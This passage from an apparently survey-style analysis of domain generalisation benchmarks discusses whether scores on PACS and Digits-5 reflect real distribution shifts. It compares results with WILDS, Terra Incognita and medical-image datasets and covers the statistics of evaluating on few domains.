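In the PACS row, the labelling rules of two pairs of styles disagree on about half of the images, far more than human annotators would. This is because Zhang and colleagues estimate each rule with a network trained on the corresponding domains. When a network trained on photos and paintings misclassifies a sketch, the error counts as a disagreement about labels. The measured concept shift is therefore close to an accuracy gap, and it can be large even when the correlation shift is zero.

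A theorem from the same paper makes it possible to check these numbers. For any classifier h in the family considered,

test error(h) ≥ maximum concept shift − covariate shift − training error(h)

For PACS this gives 0.537 − 0.325, or about 21%, as the lowest possible test error for a network that fits its training images perfectly. Zhang and colleagues trained on two domains and tested on two. For the same kind of split, *Causal-Driven Feature Evaluation for Cross-Domain Image Classification* reports an average error of 16.5% for ERM and an error of 7.4% for MMD on one split. Both are below 21%, so the estimates describe the particular networks used to make them and are not limits set by the images. The estimate of covariate shift is probably also too low, since the divergence between photos and sketches should be close to 1 for a flexible family of networks.

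Zhang and colleagues use the measures to argue that a good benchmark needs a large covariate shift, to make the test hard, and a small concept shift, to make it solvable. They built NICO++ to meet both requirements. It has more than 230,000 photos of 80 classes. All classes share ten settings, such as grass, water and dim light, and each class has ten more of its own. The photos come from searches for phrases such as "dog sitting on grass", and two annotators had to agree on each photo.

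By this standard, PACS has nearly as much covariate shift as NICO++ but far more concept shift. Its scores also vary more between random seeds. The standard deviation of ERM's accuracy was 0.82 points on PACS and 0.10 on NICO++. Zhang and colleagues suspect that concept shift causes the extra variation, but NICO++ also has more than twenty times as many images, which alone would make its scores more stable.

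### Where Digits-5 belongs

Neither *OoD-Bench* nor *NICO++* reports values for the five Digits-5 domains as a set. The MNIST-M row above covers only part of the benchmark, so the kinds of shift in Digits-5 have to be inferred from how its images were made.

Correlation shift requires a feature other than shape that predicts the digit in the training domains. MNIST and USPS have plain backgrounds for every digit, MNIST-M takes its backgrounds from random photographs, and Synthetic Digits uses a program to vary the font, colour and position. In SVHN, the colour of a house number has no obvious connection with its digits. Colour and background are therefore weak predictors of the digit in all five domains, so there is no strong correlation that could reverse in the held-out domain. House numbers probably contain more 1s than 9s, which would make the source of an image a weak clue to its label,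 as the class mix does in PACS.

The diversity shift should be large when MNIST-M is held out, because no other domain combines plain handwriting with coloured backgrounds. It should be small for SVHN, because the training data still include Synthetic Digits, which imitates it. MNIST and USPS look alike to a person, but a network could probably tell them apart by their resolution, so the measured diversity shift might be high even though the change barely affects accuracy. As Ye and colleagues point out, the size of either measure does not indicate how hard a shift is.

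### When a test exposes reliance on a misleading clue

In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) ask what a test must contain to reveal that a network relies on spurious correlations. An earlier workshop version, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, states that in the shifted data, either the spurious correlation must reverse or the spurious feature must become sufficiently noisy.

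Colored MNIST shows why a small change is not enough. The digit's shape gives the right answer for 75% of images in every domain, and colour does so for 85% of the pooled training images. Suppose a network goes by colour on a randomly chosen share w of the images and by shape on the rest. If colour is right for c% of the shifted images, then

training-domain accuracy = 75(1 − w) + 85w = 75 + 10w

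shifted accuracy = 75(1 − w) + cw = 75 − (75 − c)w

| Share w classified by colour | Training-domain accuracy (%) | Shifted accuracy, c = 80 (%) | Shifted accuracy, c = 50 (%) | Shifted accuracy, c = 10 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 77.5 | 62.5 | 42.5 |
| 1 | 85 | 80 | 50 | 10 |

With c = 80, colour is less reliable than before but still more reliable than shape, so the network that relies on it most has the highest accuracy on both sets. Relying on colour is harmful only when c falls below 75, at which point higher accuracy in the training domains goes with lower accuracy on the shifted data.

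Many benchmarks show the opposite pattern, known as accuracy on the line, in which models that are more accurate on new images from the training domains also tend to be more accurate on the shifted images. Researchers usually compute the correlation after applying a probit transformation (the inverse of the normal distribution function) to both accuracies, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%.

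Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues argue that accuracy on the line is a warning sign. If a shift met their condition, relying on spurious features would raise accuracy on the training domains and lower it on the test domain, so the pattern would disappear. They found the pattern in most of the leading datasets they examined and concluded that these datasets are "misspecified for evaluating robustness to spurious correlations". To build better datasets, they suggest looking for events that changed the data naturally, such as a pandemic.

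However, what researchers can infer about the data from this pattern depends on which models they compare. Suppose five networks all use colour for 20% of the images, with c = 10, but their accuracy at reading shapes ranges from 55% to 75%. Their training-domain accuracies then range from 61% to 77%, and their shifted accuracies from 46% to 62%. Plotted against each other, these accuracies lie exactly on a rising line, even though every network loses 15 percentage points because of colour. Accuracy on the line can therefore mean that a misleading clue does no harm, or just that the models differ more in general quality than in how much they use the clue.

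Sketches in PACS are probably an example of the second case. They have almost no texture, and a missing clue can't predict anything, so they resemble c = 50 in the table more than c = 10. Accuracy on sketches rose when Somavarapu and colleagues made networks less dependent on colour and texture. Relying on these clues therefore lowers accuracy on sketches, even though models that do better in the training domains also tend to do better on sketches.

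The choice of held-out domain matters for correlation shift too. On Colored MNIST, the TCRI paper reports that its baseline methods scored well in the +90% and +80% domains and poorly in the −90% domain. Adding a fourth domain at +70% barely changed this, but adding one at −80% instead made the results much more even, because the training data then included an example of the reversed relation between colour and label. An average over held-out domains would mix the one test where colour misleads with several where it helps.

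### Searching the sketches for a reversed pattern

An average over images can hide a reversal as well. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, describe OODSelect, a method that searches a test set for images on which better models do worse. For PACS they held out sketches and proceeded as follows:

1. They trained 2,804 models on photos, paintings and cartoons, ranging from AlexNet to vision transformers, some pretrained and some not. They recorded each model's accuracy on new images from those three domains and which of the 3,929 sketches it classified correctly.
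2. They gave each sketch a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusted the weights by gradient descent, to make the correlation between training-domain accuracy and accuracy on the weighted sketches as low as possible. A penalty kept the total weight near a chosen number of sketches.
3. They measured the correlation for the selected sketches on models that had played no part in the selection.

Pearson correlation measures how well the points fit a straight line. Spearman correlation uses only the order of the models, so a few extreme models affect it less.

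| Number of sketches | Pearson, selected by OODSelect | Pearson, random sketches | Spearman, selected by OODSelect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | −0.30 | 0.79 | 0.35 |
| 500 | −0.22 | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| 750 | 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.43 |
| 2,000 | 0.29 | 0.82 | 0.48 |
| 3,929 (all) | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

Across all its sketches, PACS shows accuracy on the line, with a correlation of 0.81. The correlation was negative only in small selections made by OODSelect. The largest selection to reach −0.30, the paper's threshold for a reversed pattern, has 250 sketches, 6% of the total. This result is doubtful because the correlation is less than two standard errors from zero (the standard error is 0.17) and the Spearman correlation for the same sketches is positive. A few unusual models may have produced the negative value. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues warn that the PACS selection may be too small or noisy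 to be informative.

Wrong labels could contribute too. If a sketch of a dog is labelled "horse", a weak model will sometimes answer "horse" by mistake and be marked correct, while a strong one almost never will. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues argue that OODSelect does not simply pick out difficult or mislabelled images, because the correlation is usually near zero for the images misclassified most often. This rules out difficulty as the main explanation, but some of the 250 sketches could still be mislabelled.

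The method finds much larger subsets on other datasets. On a set of chest X-rays, 55,000 of 71,433 images had a correlation of −0.46, and on Terra Incognita, 1,500 of 6,122 had a correlation of −0.40. The weak result on PACS is therefore unlikely to mean that the method can't find reversals, and it fits the estimate by Ye and colleagues that PACS has almost no correlation shift.

A correlation that helps over a whole test set does not help a patient in a group for which it fails. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues mention the opposing view that such a correlation is not spurious, which is right for average accuracy.

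### Equal accuracy on one style, different accuracy on another

Accuracy on the line does not always hold. With sketches and photos in PACS, models with almost the same high accuracy on one style can differ widely on the other, which produces a nearly vertical line when the two accuracies are plotted. The training images evidently do not determine which features a model learns. One model may learn outlines while another learns features that work only in the training style, and both can be equally accurate until the style changes.

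This is compatible with the correlation of 0.81 for held-out sketches, because the vertical pattern concerns models of similar accuracy, while the 2,804 models in that experiment ranged from poor to excellent. In a subset of those models whose training-domain scores were a fifth as spread out, the correlation would fall to about 0.27, assuming the relation is linear and the scatter around it is constant. The two experiments may also differ in their training data, since one pools three styles and the other compares a single pair.

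The vertical pattern matters more than the overall line when comparing methods. Serious candidates all do well in the training domains, so they belong to the group in which training-domain accuracy predicts little. This is one reason why training-domain validation can pick a poor checkpoint, as Liu and colleagues found. It also means a PACS test adds information that an ordinary test on photos would not, even if the correlation isn't reversed.

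### A test of style, as intended

Li and colleagues built PACS to test whether networks can cope with a new style, and by every measure above it contains a large change of style. Given that purpose, its lack of correlation shift is not a flaw. The lack matters when someone cites a PACS score as evidence that a method avoids spurious correlations in general, for instance that it would recognise a cow on a beach. It also makes PACS an unfair test of methods such as IRM and VREx, which are meant to handle correlations that change between domains.

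Researchers can create correlation shift from the same images by changing which classes appear in which domains. In the class-wise split of PACS by Sivaprasad and colleagues, style became a misleading clue to the class, and gradient reversal went from scoring below ERM to scoring above it. Zhang and colleagues did something similar with NICO++, using one arrangement in which a setting such as grass could appear with one class in training and another at test time. StableNet, which weights the training images to make features statistically independent of one another, scored 77.4% on this arrangement and ERM scored 74.2%. On a second arrangement, designed to avoid such correlations between the main settings and the classes, StableNet scored 78.2% and ERM 78.0%. StableNet's lead shrank from 3.2 points to 0.2, as one would expect if it mainly helps against misleading clues, though the comparison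 has no error bars.

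## Whether results carry over to shifts met in use

Someone who picks a method for its high PACS score usually wants to use it on other images, such as those of tissue samples from a new hospital. This is reasonable if methods rank in roughly the same order from one dataset to the next, but there is little evidence on whether they do. When researchers have tested the same methods on PACS and on field data, the two rankings have sometimes agreed well and sometimes hardly at all. The size of a method's lead on PACS is also a poor predictor of its lead elsewhere.

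### Cameras, hospitals and satellites

Terra Incognita consists of wildlife photos from camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by heat or movement. Each camera location is a domain. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) randomly picked 20 locations in the American Southwest, which gave them 57,868 images covering 15 classes of animal. They trained a network on ten locations, then tested it on other images from those locations and on images from nine new ones.

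| Input | Error, training locations (%) | Error, new locations (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 19.1 | 41.0 |
| Image cropped to the animal | 8.1 | 19.6 |

Cropping removes most of the background and more than halves the error, but the error is still over twice as high at new locations as at those seen in training. The cameras also differ in lighting, angle and type, and these differences remain after cropping.

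Beery and colleagues tried an adversarial method, similar to DANN, for making locations look alike to the network, and saw no improvement over their baseline. In the comparison of 16 methods by Ye and colleagues, the rank correlation between PACS and Terra Incognita was only about 0.4. Terra Incognita is also far from saturated, since the best CLIP-based method tested by Teterwak and colleagues misclassified about 40% of its photos.

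Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, assembled ten datasets with the help of specialists in each field. In three of them, the domains arise as follows:

| Dataset | Task | Why the domains differ | Training and test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | Name one of 182 animal species | 323 camera traps with different views, lighting and wildlife | Different cameras |
| Camelyon17 | Detect tumour tissue in lymph nodes | Five hospitals with different patients, stains and scanners | Different hospitals |
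| FMoW | Name one of 62 land uses in a satellite image | Building and other changes over 16 years, in five world regions | Before 2013, and from 2016 on |

Nobody chose these hospitals or years to look as different as possible, but Koh and colleagues kept only shifts that substantially lowered the performance of ordinary models. They left out, for example, a dataset for recognising objects in driving scenes from different places. WILDS is therefore not a random sample of real shifts, and it can't show how common the harmful ones are.

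Koh and colleagues compared ERM with CORAL, IRM and GroupDRO. The table adds the DomainBed scores for the same methods on PACS, as well as a fourth WILDS dataset, RxRx1. In RxRx1, a network must identify from microscope images which genetic treatment cells received, and the domains are batches of experiments.

| Dataset and measure (%) | ERM | CORAL | IRM | GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS, average accuracy (DomainBed, 2020) | 85.7 | 86.0 | 84.4 | 84.1 |
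| iWildCam, macro F1 | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| Camelyon17, accuracy | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| RxRx1, accuracy | 29.9 | 28.4 | 8.2 | 23.0 |
| FMoW, accuracy in the worst region | 32.3 | 31.7 | 30.0 | 30.8 |

On these four datasets, the only method that beats ERM is CORAL, which scores 1.8 points higher in macro F1 on iWildCam. Macro F1 gives rare species as much weight as common ones.

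The rank correlation with PACS is 0.8 for iWildCam, 0.6 for RxRx1 and FMoW, and −0.4 for Camelyon17, where CORAL falls from first to last. Four methods are too few to conclude much from this, because two unrelated rankings of four would match perfectly one time in 24. Scores on Camelyon17 also have a standard deviation of six to eight points between runs. The sizes of the differences are more informative. IRM is 1.3 points behind ERM on PACS but 16 points behind on iWildCam and 22 on RxRx1, and nobody could have predicted such large gaps from the PACS results.

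In DomainBed, choosing settings by accuracy on a left-out training domain gave the lowest scores, but Koh and colleagues found that validating on separate reserved domains, such as additional cameras, worked at least as well as validating on the training domains. They suggest the number of domains as one possible explanation. With more than 200 cameras in the training set, setting some aside removes little of the variety, whereas setting aside one of the three PACS training domains removes a third of it.

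### Comparisons across many kinds of shift

Three large studies looked for patterns across datasets. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested existing ImageNet models on altered and unaltered photos. *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (Wiles, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) trained models with many methods under controlled shifts. *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* (Wenzel, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, 2022) fine-tuned pretrained networks on one dataset and tested them on others with the same classes.

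| Study | Models | Tests | PACS or digits included? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taori and colleagues | 204 ImageNet models | 213 test conditions | Neither |
| Wiles and colleagues | 19 methods, over 85,000 models | Six datasets, three kinds of shift | Neither |
| Wenzel and colleagues | Nine architectures, over 31,000 networks | 172 pairs of datasets | PACS |

None of the three studies measures whether a domain generalisation method's rank on PACS or Digits-5 predicts its rank on field data. Wenzel and colleagues include PACS but compare architectures and ways of fine-tuning, not domain generalisation methods. The studies do show how far results carry over between other datasets.

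Taori and colleagues distinguish synthetic shifts, which alter existing images by means such as adding noise or changing the style, from natural shifts between sets of unaltered images. They found that robustness to synthetic shifts predicted robustness to natural shifts weakly at best. By their definition, the shift from MNIST to MNIST-M is synthetic and the shifts between PACS domains are natural. However, the natural shifts they studied were between sets of photos or video frames, which differ much less than photos and sketches do.

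They also separate robustness from general accuracy. Suppose model A scores 80% on ordinary images and 75% on shifted ones, and model B scores 90% and 76%. B is more accurate on the shifted images, but it also loses 14 points to A's five. Taori and colleagues define the effective robustness of a model f as

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is accuracy on ordinary images and acc₂ is accuracy on shifted ones. The function β gives the acc₂ expected of a model with a given acc₁ and no special robustness technique, and it is estimated from 78 such models trained on ImageNet. Most robustness techniques added little or nothing to this expected accuracy on natural shifts. The main exceptions among accurate models were trained on far more data and scored about one to two points above the expected value, but one model trained on 300 million images scored slightly below it.

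The choice of dataset mattered at least as much in the experiments by Wiles and colleagues. One of their three shifts matches the PACS test because some values of an attribute, such as the hospital, are absent from training. Under this shift, pretraining on ImageNet worked best on their artificial datasets, which show simple shapes and objects. On Camelyon17 the best choices were random alterations of the images or DANN, which had scored below ERM on PACS in DomainBed. On iWildCam the best choice was a different architecture.

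One ranking of methods can't hold everywhere, because a method that helps on one dataset can hurt on another. Random colour changes were essential on two of the artificial datasets, where colour is irrelevant to the label, but lowered accuracy on Camelyon17, perhaps because the colour of stained tissue carries information. Even within one dataset, swapping the attribute to be predicted with the one that changes in the test could erase the differences between methods. Every method generalised perfectly when the task was to name the colour of new shapes, but naming shapes in new colours was harder.

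Wiles and colleagues conclude that nobody can pick the best method from the dataset alone. In *OOD-Chameleon*, Jiang and Teney (2024) trained a small network to do this, choosing among five methods, including ERM and GroupDRO, from inputs that include the size of the training set and the strength of three kinds of shift. On new datasets and shifts, its choices gave lower error than always using any single method. This suggests that the best method depends predictably on the shift. But their main setup needs labels for the misleading attribute, and the network can be expected to work only on shifts similar to those it was trained on.

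Wenzel and colleagues found slightly more encouraging results for benchmarks. The best predictor of a network's accuracy on one shifted dataset was its accuracy on the other shifted datasets for the same task. Accuracy on cartoons can therefore help predict accuracy on sketches, but the results don't show that it helps predict accuracy on tissue images, because each comparison stayed within one task. When networks were almost equally accurate on ordinary images but differed on shifted ones, their ranking seemed largely random from one pair of datasets to the next.

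### The same methods on PACS and on medical images

A study from 2026 makes the comparison with medicine more directly. Chaves, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domains through Subspace-Aware Model Merging*, tested eight ways of merging models on PACS, Terra Incognita, images of skin lesions and images of the retina. Merging works like this:

1. Start from a pretrained CLIP model and fine-tune one copy on each training domain.
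2. Subtract the original weights from each copy, which leaves the change that each domain caused.
3. Combine these changes, for example by adding them up or by first removing those that conflict.
4. Add the result to the original weights and test the merged model on the held-out domain.

These are the results for the smaller of two networks. The medical columns give balanced accuracy, which weights every class equally.

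| Merging method | PACS (%) | Terra Incognita (%) | Skin (%) | Retina (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSV | 95.8 | 47.7 | 44.2 | 38.4 |
| TIES | 95.8 | 47.0 | 50.4 | 37.8 |
| SCORE | 95.7 | 46.9 | 50.1 | 35.9 |
| MagMax | 95.5 | 43.6 | 43.3 | 41.1 |
| Iso-C | 95.4 | 36.5 | 32.9 | 33.0 |
| PCB | 95.4 | 40.8 | 38.4 | 35.5 |
| Iso-CTS | 95.3 | 32.9 | 29.6 | 33.6 |
| Task Arithmetic | 93.4 | 40.5 | 32.2 | 40.0 |
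| Original CLIP, no fine-tuning | 94.9 | 22.7 | 23.1 | 24.4 |

The rank correlations between PACS and the other three datasets, calculated from the unrounded scores, are:

| Network | Terra Incognita | Skin | Retina |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller (ViT-B/32) | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.21 |
| Larger (ViT-L/14) | 0.43 | 0.93 | 0.58 |

With eight methods, a correlation between rankings must reach about 0.74 to be significant at the 5% level. By this standard, the PACS ranking agrees with the skin ranking for both networks, with the Terra Incognita ranking for only one, and with the retina ranking for neither. Skin and retina images are both medical, so the field of application alone does not determine whether a ranking carries over.

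The agreement on skin images is the best evidence here in favour of PACS, but it has weaknesses. Some of the eight methods are closely related, so they are not eight independent cases. The larger network's PACS scores span only 0.12 points, or about a dozen images, so chance could easily reorder them.

PACS scores also understate how much the choice of method matters. The smaller network's scores, excluding those for Task Arithmetic, span half a point on PACS and 21 points on skin images. A poor PACS score is not enough reason to dismiss a method. Task Arithmetic lowers CLIP's accuracy on PACS and comes last there, but on the retina images it is second best and far ahead of the original model.

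The experiment does not include ERM on the pooled images, because Chaves and colleagues assume the training data are no longer available. It therefore can't settle whether methods that beat ERM on PACS also beat it on medical images.

None of these comparisons includes Digits-5. A related task is reading handwritten Chinese characters after training only on printed fonts, which *Towards Reliable Domain Generalization* uses to test 18 methods. Eight of them also appear in DomainBed's 2020 results, and the rank correlation between their scores on the characters and on PACS is about 0.6. CORAL ranks first on both, beating ERM by 0.3 points on PACS and by 11 points on the characters. DANN trails ERM by one point on PACS and by 22 points on the characters.

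Preprocessing the images improved accuracy more than changing the method did. Converting them from greyscale to pure black and white raised ERM's accuracy from 16% to 61%, and the best of the 17 other methods added another 17 points. The choice of training fonts also changed the ranking of the methods.

### What four or five domains can show

Suppose for now that domains really are random draws from a single distribution (a meta-distribution). A test on k randomly drawn domains then works like an opinion poll with k respondents. If a network reaches an acceptable accuracy on all k, the share q of domains on which it would fail could still be as high as

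q = 1 − 0.05^(1/k)

at 95% confidence. This follows from setting (1 − q)ᵏ, the chance of passing every test, equal to 0.05.

| Test domains passed | Failing share could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 9 | 28% |
| 59 | 5% |

The first row applies to any single network in a PACS test. The four runs share most of their training data, so they are not independent tests.

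The same limit applies to comparisons between two methods. If two methods were equally good, one of them would still win on all four PACS domains one time in eight, and on all five Digits-5 domains one time in 16, so neither result is significant at the 5% level. In the original PACS paper, Li and colleagues' method beat ERM by 2.2 points on average, with differences of −0.4, 3.8, 1.8 and 3.4 points in the four domains. If the four styles were a random sample of styles, the 95% confidence interval for the average lead would be −0.9 to 5.3 points. More images or repeated runs would not narrow this interval much.

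PACS and Digits-5 are not random samples, so even these wide limits don't strictly apply to them. Hand-picking can have an advantage, because a method that copes with both photos and sketches may well cope with styles in between. But that argument covers drawing styles and doesn't extend to a new hospital, whose images don't fall between photos and sketches.

The number of training domains also matters. Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, ask how many random domains a learner needs to do well on nearly all domains, not just on average. They count a classifier as successful on a domain if its error is at most τ, say 30%. Their only assumption about how the domains are related is that some available classifier has an error below τ by some margin on every domain.

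Their answer depends on a number d, the domain shattering dimension. A group of domains is "shattered" if, for every way of dividing it in two, some classifier has an error below τ − α on all the domains in the first part and above τ on all those in the second. The size of the largest shattered group is d. When d is large, good results on some domains leave results on others uncertain.

The learner picks the classifier whose worst error on any training domain is lowest. With n training domains, and with probability at least 1 − δ, the share of all domains on which this classifier fails is at most of the order of

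(d log² n + log(1/δ)) / n

Dwork and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better in general, so the number of training domains needed grows roughly in proportion to d, and halving the share of failures takes about twice as many domains. If all the domains are similar enough, d is 1. Nobody has worked out d for deep networks on photos and sketches, and the result leaves out constants, so it gives no figure for PACS. But three training domains can guarantee a low failure rate only if d is very small.

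The same paper explains why ordinary averaging can mislead. Suppose one classifier has a 30% error on every domain, while another has no errors on half of the domains and a 50% error on the rest. ERM selects the second because its average error is 25%, although a 50% error on a two-class problem is no better than guessing. An average over held-out domains would also rank the second classifier higher, for the same reason.

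### What real shifts have that these benchmarks lack

Digits-5 and PACS have a fixed set of classes and a few sharply separated domains. Shifts met in use are often less tidy.

Many of the changes a network meets in use are gradual. When Beery and colleagues tried splitting camera-trap photos at a single date, the later images were harder to classify because the vegetation and the mix of animals had changed with the seasons. They assigned odd and even days to different sets to keep this effect out of their experiment, but it would still affect a network in use. PACS images have no time order, so they can't show how quickly a network's accuracy declines or when to retrain it.

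Class frequencies change too. The mix of species in Terra Incognita differs between camera locations, usually with a few common animals and many rare ones at each. The class mix of PACS also varies between styles, but only because of how Li and colleagues collected the images. The usual PACS score gives little weight to rare classes, which may be the ones that matter. iWildCam uses macro F1 because ecologists often care most about endangered species.

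Images met in use may also contain entirely new classes. Beery, Morris and Yang (2019), in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, report that accuracy can collapse when a model is moved to another region, partly because the new region has species that were absent from the training data. *The iWildCam 2019 Challenge Dataset* (2019) was built to test this, with a test region whose species only partly overlap with those in the training data. The standard PACS test uses the same classes in training and testing, so it doesn't measure whether a network can detect images that fit none of its labels.

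The boundaries between domains can also be unclear. The wheat images in WILDS come from 12 countries, and each domain contains the images from one session, taken at a particular place and time with a particular sensor. The sessions also differ in light and growth stage. Grouping the same images by country, sensor or growth stage instead might change what a method that compares domains learns. PACS has borderline images too, but its domain labels don't show which ones they are.

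Finally, the harm can fall mainly on one group of people. The task in CivilComments, a text dataset in WILDS, is to classify online comments as toxic or non-toxic. ERM's average accuracy is 92%. Koh and colleagues also measured accuracy separately on the toxic and non-toxic comments that mention particular groups of people, such as a religion or a race, and the lowest accuracy was 56%. GroupDRO raised it to 70%, but ranked eighth out of nine methods on PACS with training-domain validation, so anyone who used PACS to choose a method would probably have ruled it out.

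Shifts can also combine. On FMoW, accuracy differed between world regions only when the test images came from later years, so testing a change of region and a change of date separately would have missed the difference.

### Why small benchmarks are still useful

PACS has fewer than 10,000 images, while Camelyon17 has 46 times as many and FMoW 52 times as many. A full DomainBed search on PACS takes 240 training runs for one method, so dataset size largely determines who has enough compute to do it properly. Researchers can test an idea on Digits-5 using a small network without pretraining.

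Small benchmarks are also good for finding out why a method works or fails. Moving to a new camera trap changes the background, lighting, angle and wildlife together, whereas MNIST-M changes only the colour and background. Koh and colleagues argue for benchmarks with isolated shifts for the same reason, and mention that training on artificially blurred images improved accuracy on photos with real blur. On PACS, experiments with stylised training images showed how much networks rely on texture. A researcher can find a fault like this in an afternoon and then check whether it matters in real use.

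GroupDRO and Task Arithmetic both rank low on PACS but do well on at least one field dataset, so a low PACS rank is not enough to discard a method. This is a reason to use PACS for diagnosis rather than for selecting methods.

### What a better test would report

A more informative test would include field datasets that resemble the intended use, and report the result for each one as well as the average. With the average alone, a reader couldn't distinguish a method that gains ten points on skin images and loses ten on retina images from one that changes neither result.

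It would also need a suitable reference accuracy. Koh and colleagues recommend training a second model on the same number of images, drawn from both the training and test domains, and testing both models on the same test domain. On FMoW, accuracy in the worst region was 48.6% with the mixed data and 32.3% with ordinary training. Like the target-trained ceiling, this comparison rules out harder test images as the cause of the gap. It can also show that a low score has little to do with distribution shift. In police data on street stops in New York, predictions were worse for some racial groups and places, but training specifically on those groups or places did not help. Koh and colleagues suspect that the data for them were noisier, possibly because of biased policing.

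Several other details would make results easier to interpret:

- **How the domains were chosen, and how many there are.** With many domains, researchers can give a confidence interval over domains for the difference between two methods.
- **The results in the worst domains.** For product reviews, WILDS reports the accuracy for the user at the tenth percentile, so good results for most users cannot hide poor results for some.
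- **Accuracy on new images from the training domains.** Readers can then judge whether a method is more robust or just more accurate in general, as Taori and colleagues propose.
- **Results with other training domains.** *Towards Reliable Domain Generalization* suggests two checks: whether a method keeps its lead when the training domains are swapped for others, and whether it improves when researchers add a domain that looks unlike the test data. ERM failed the second check on Chinese characters, where adding a dissimilar group of fonts lowered its accuracy.
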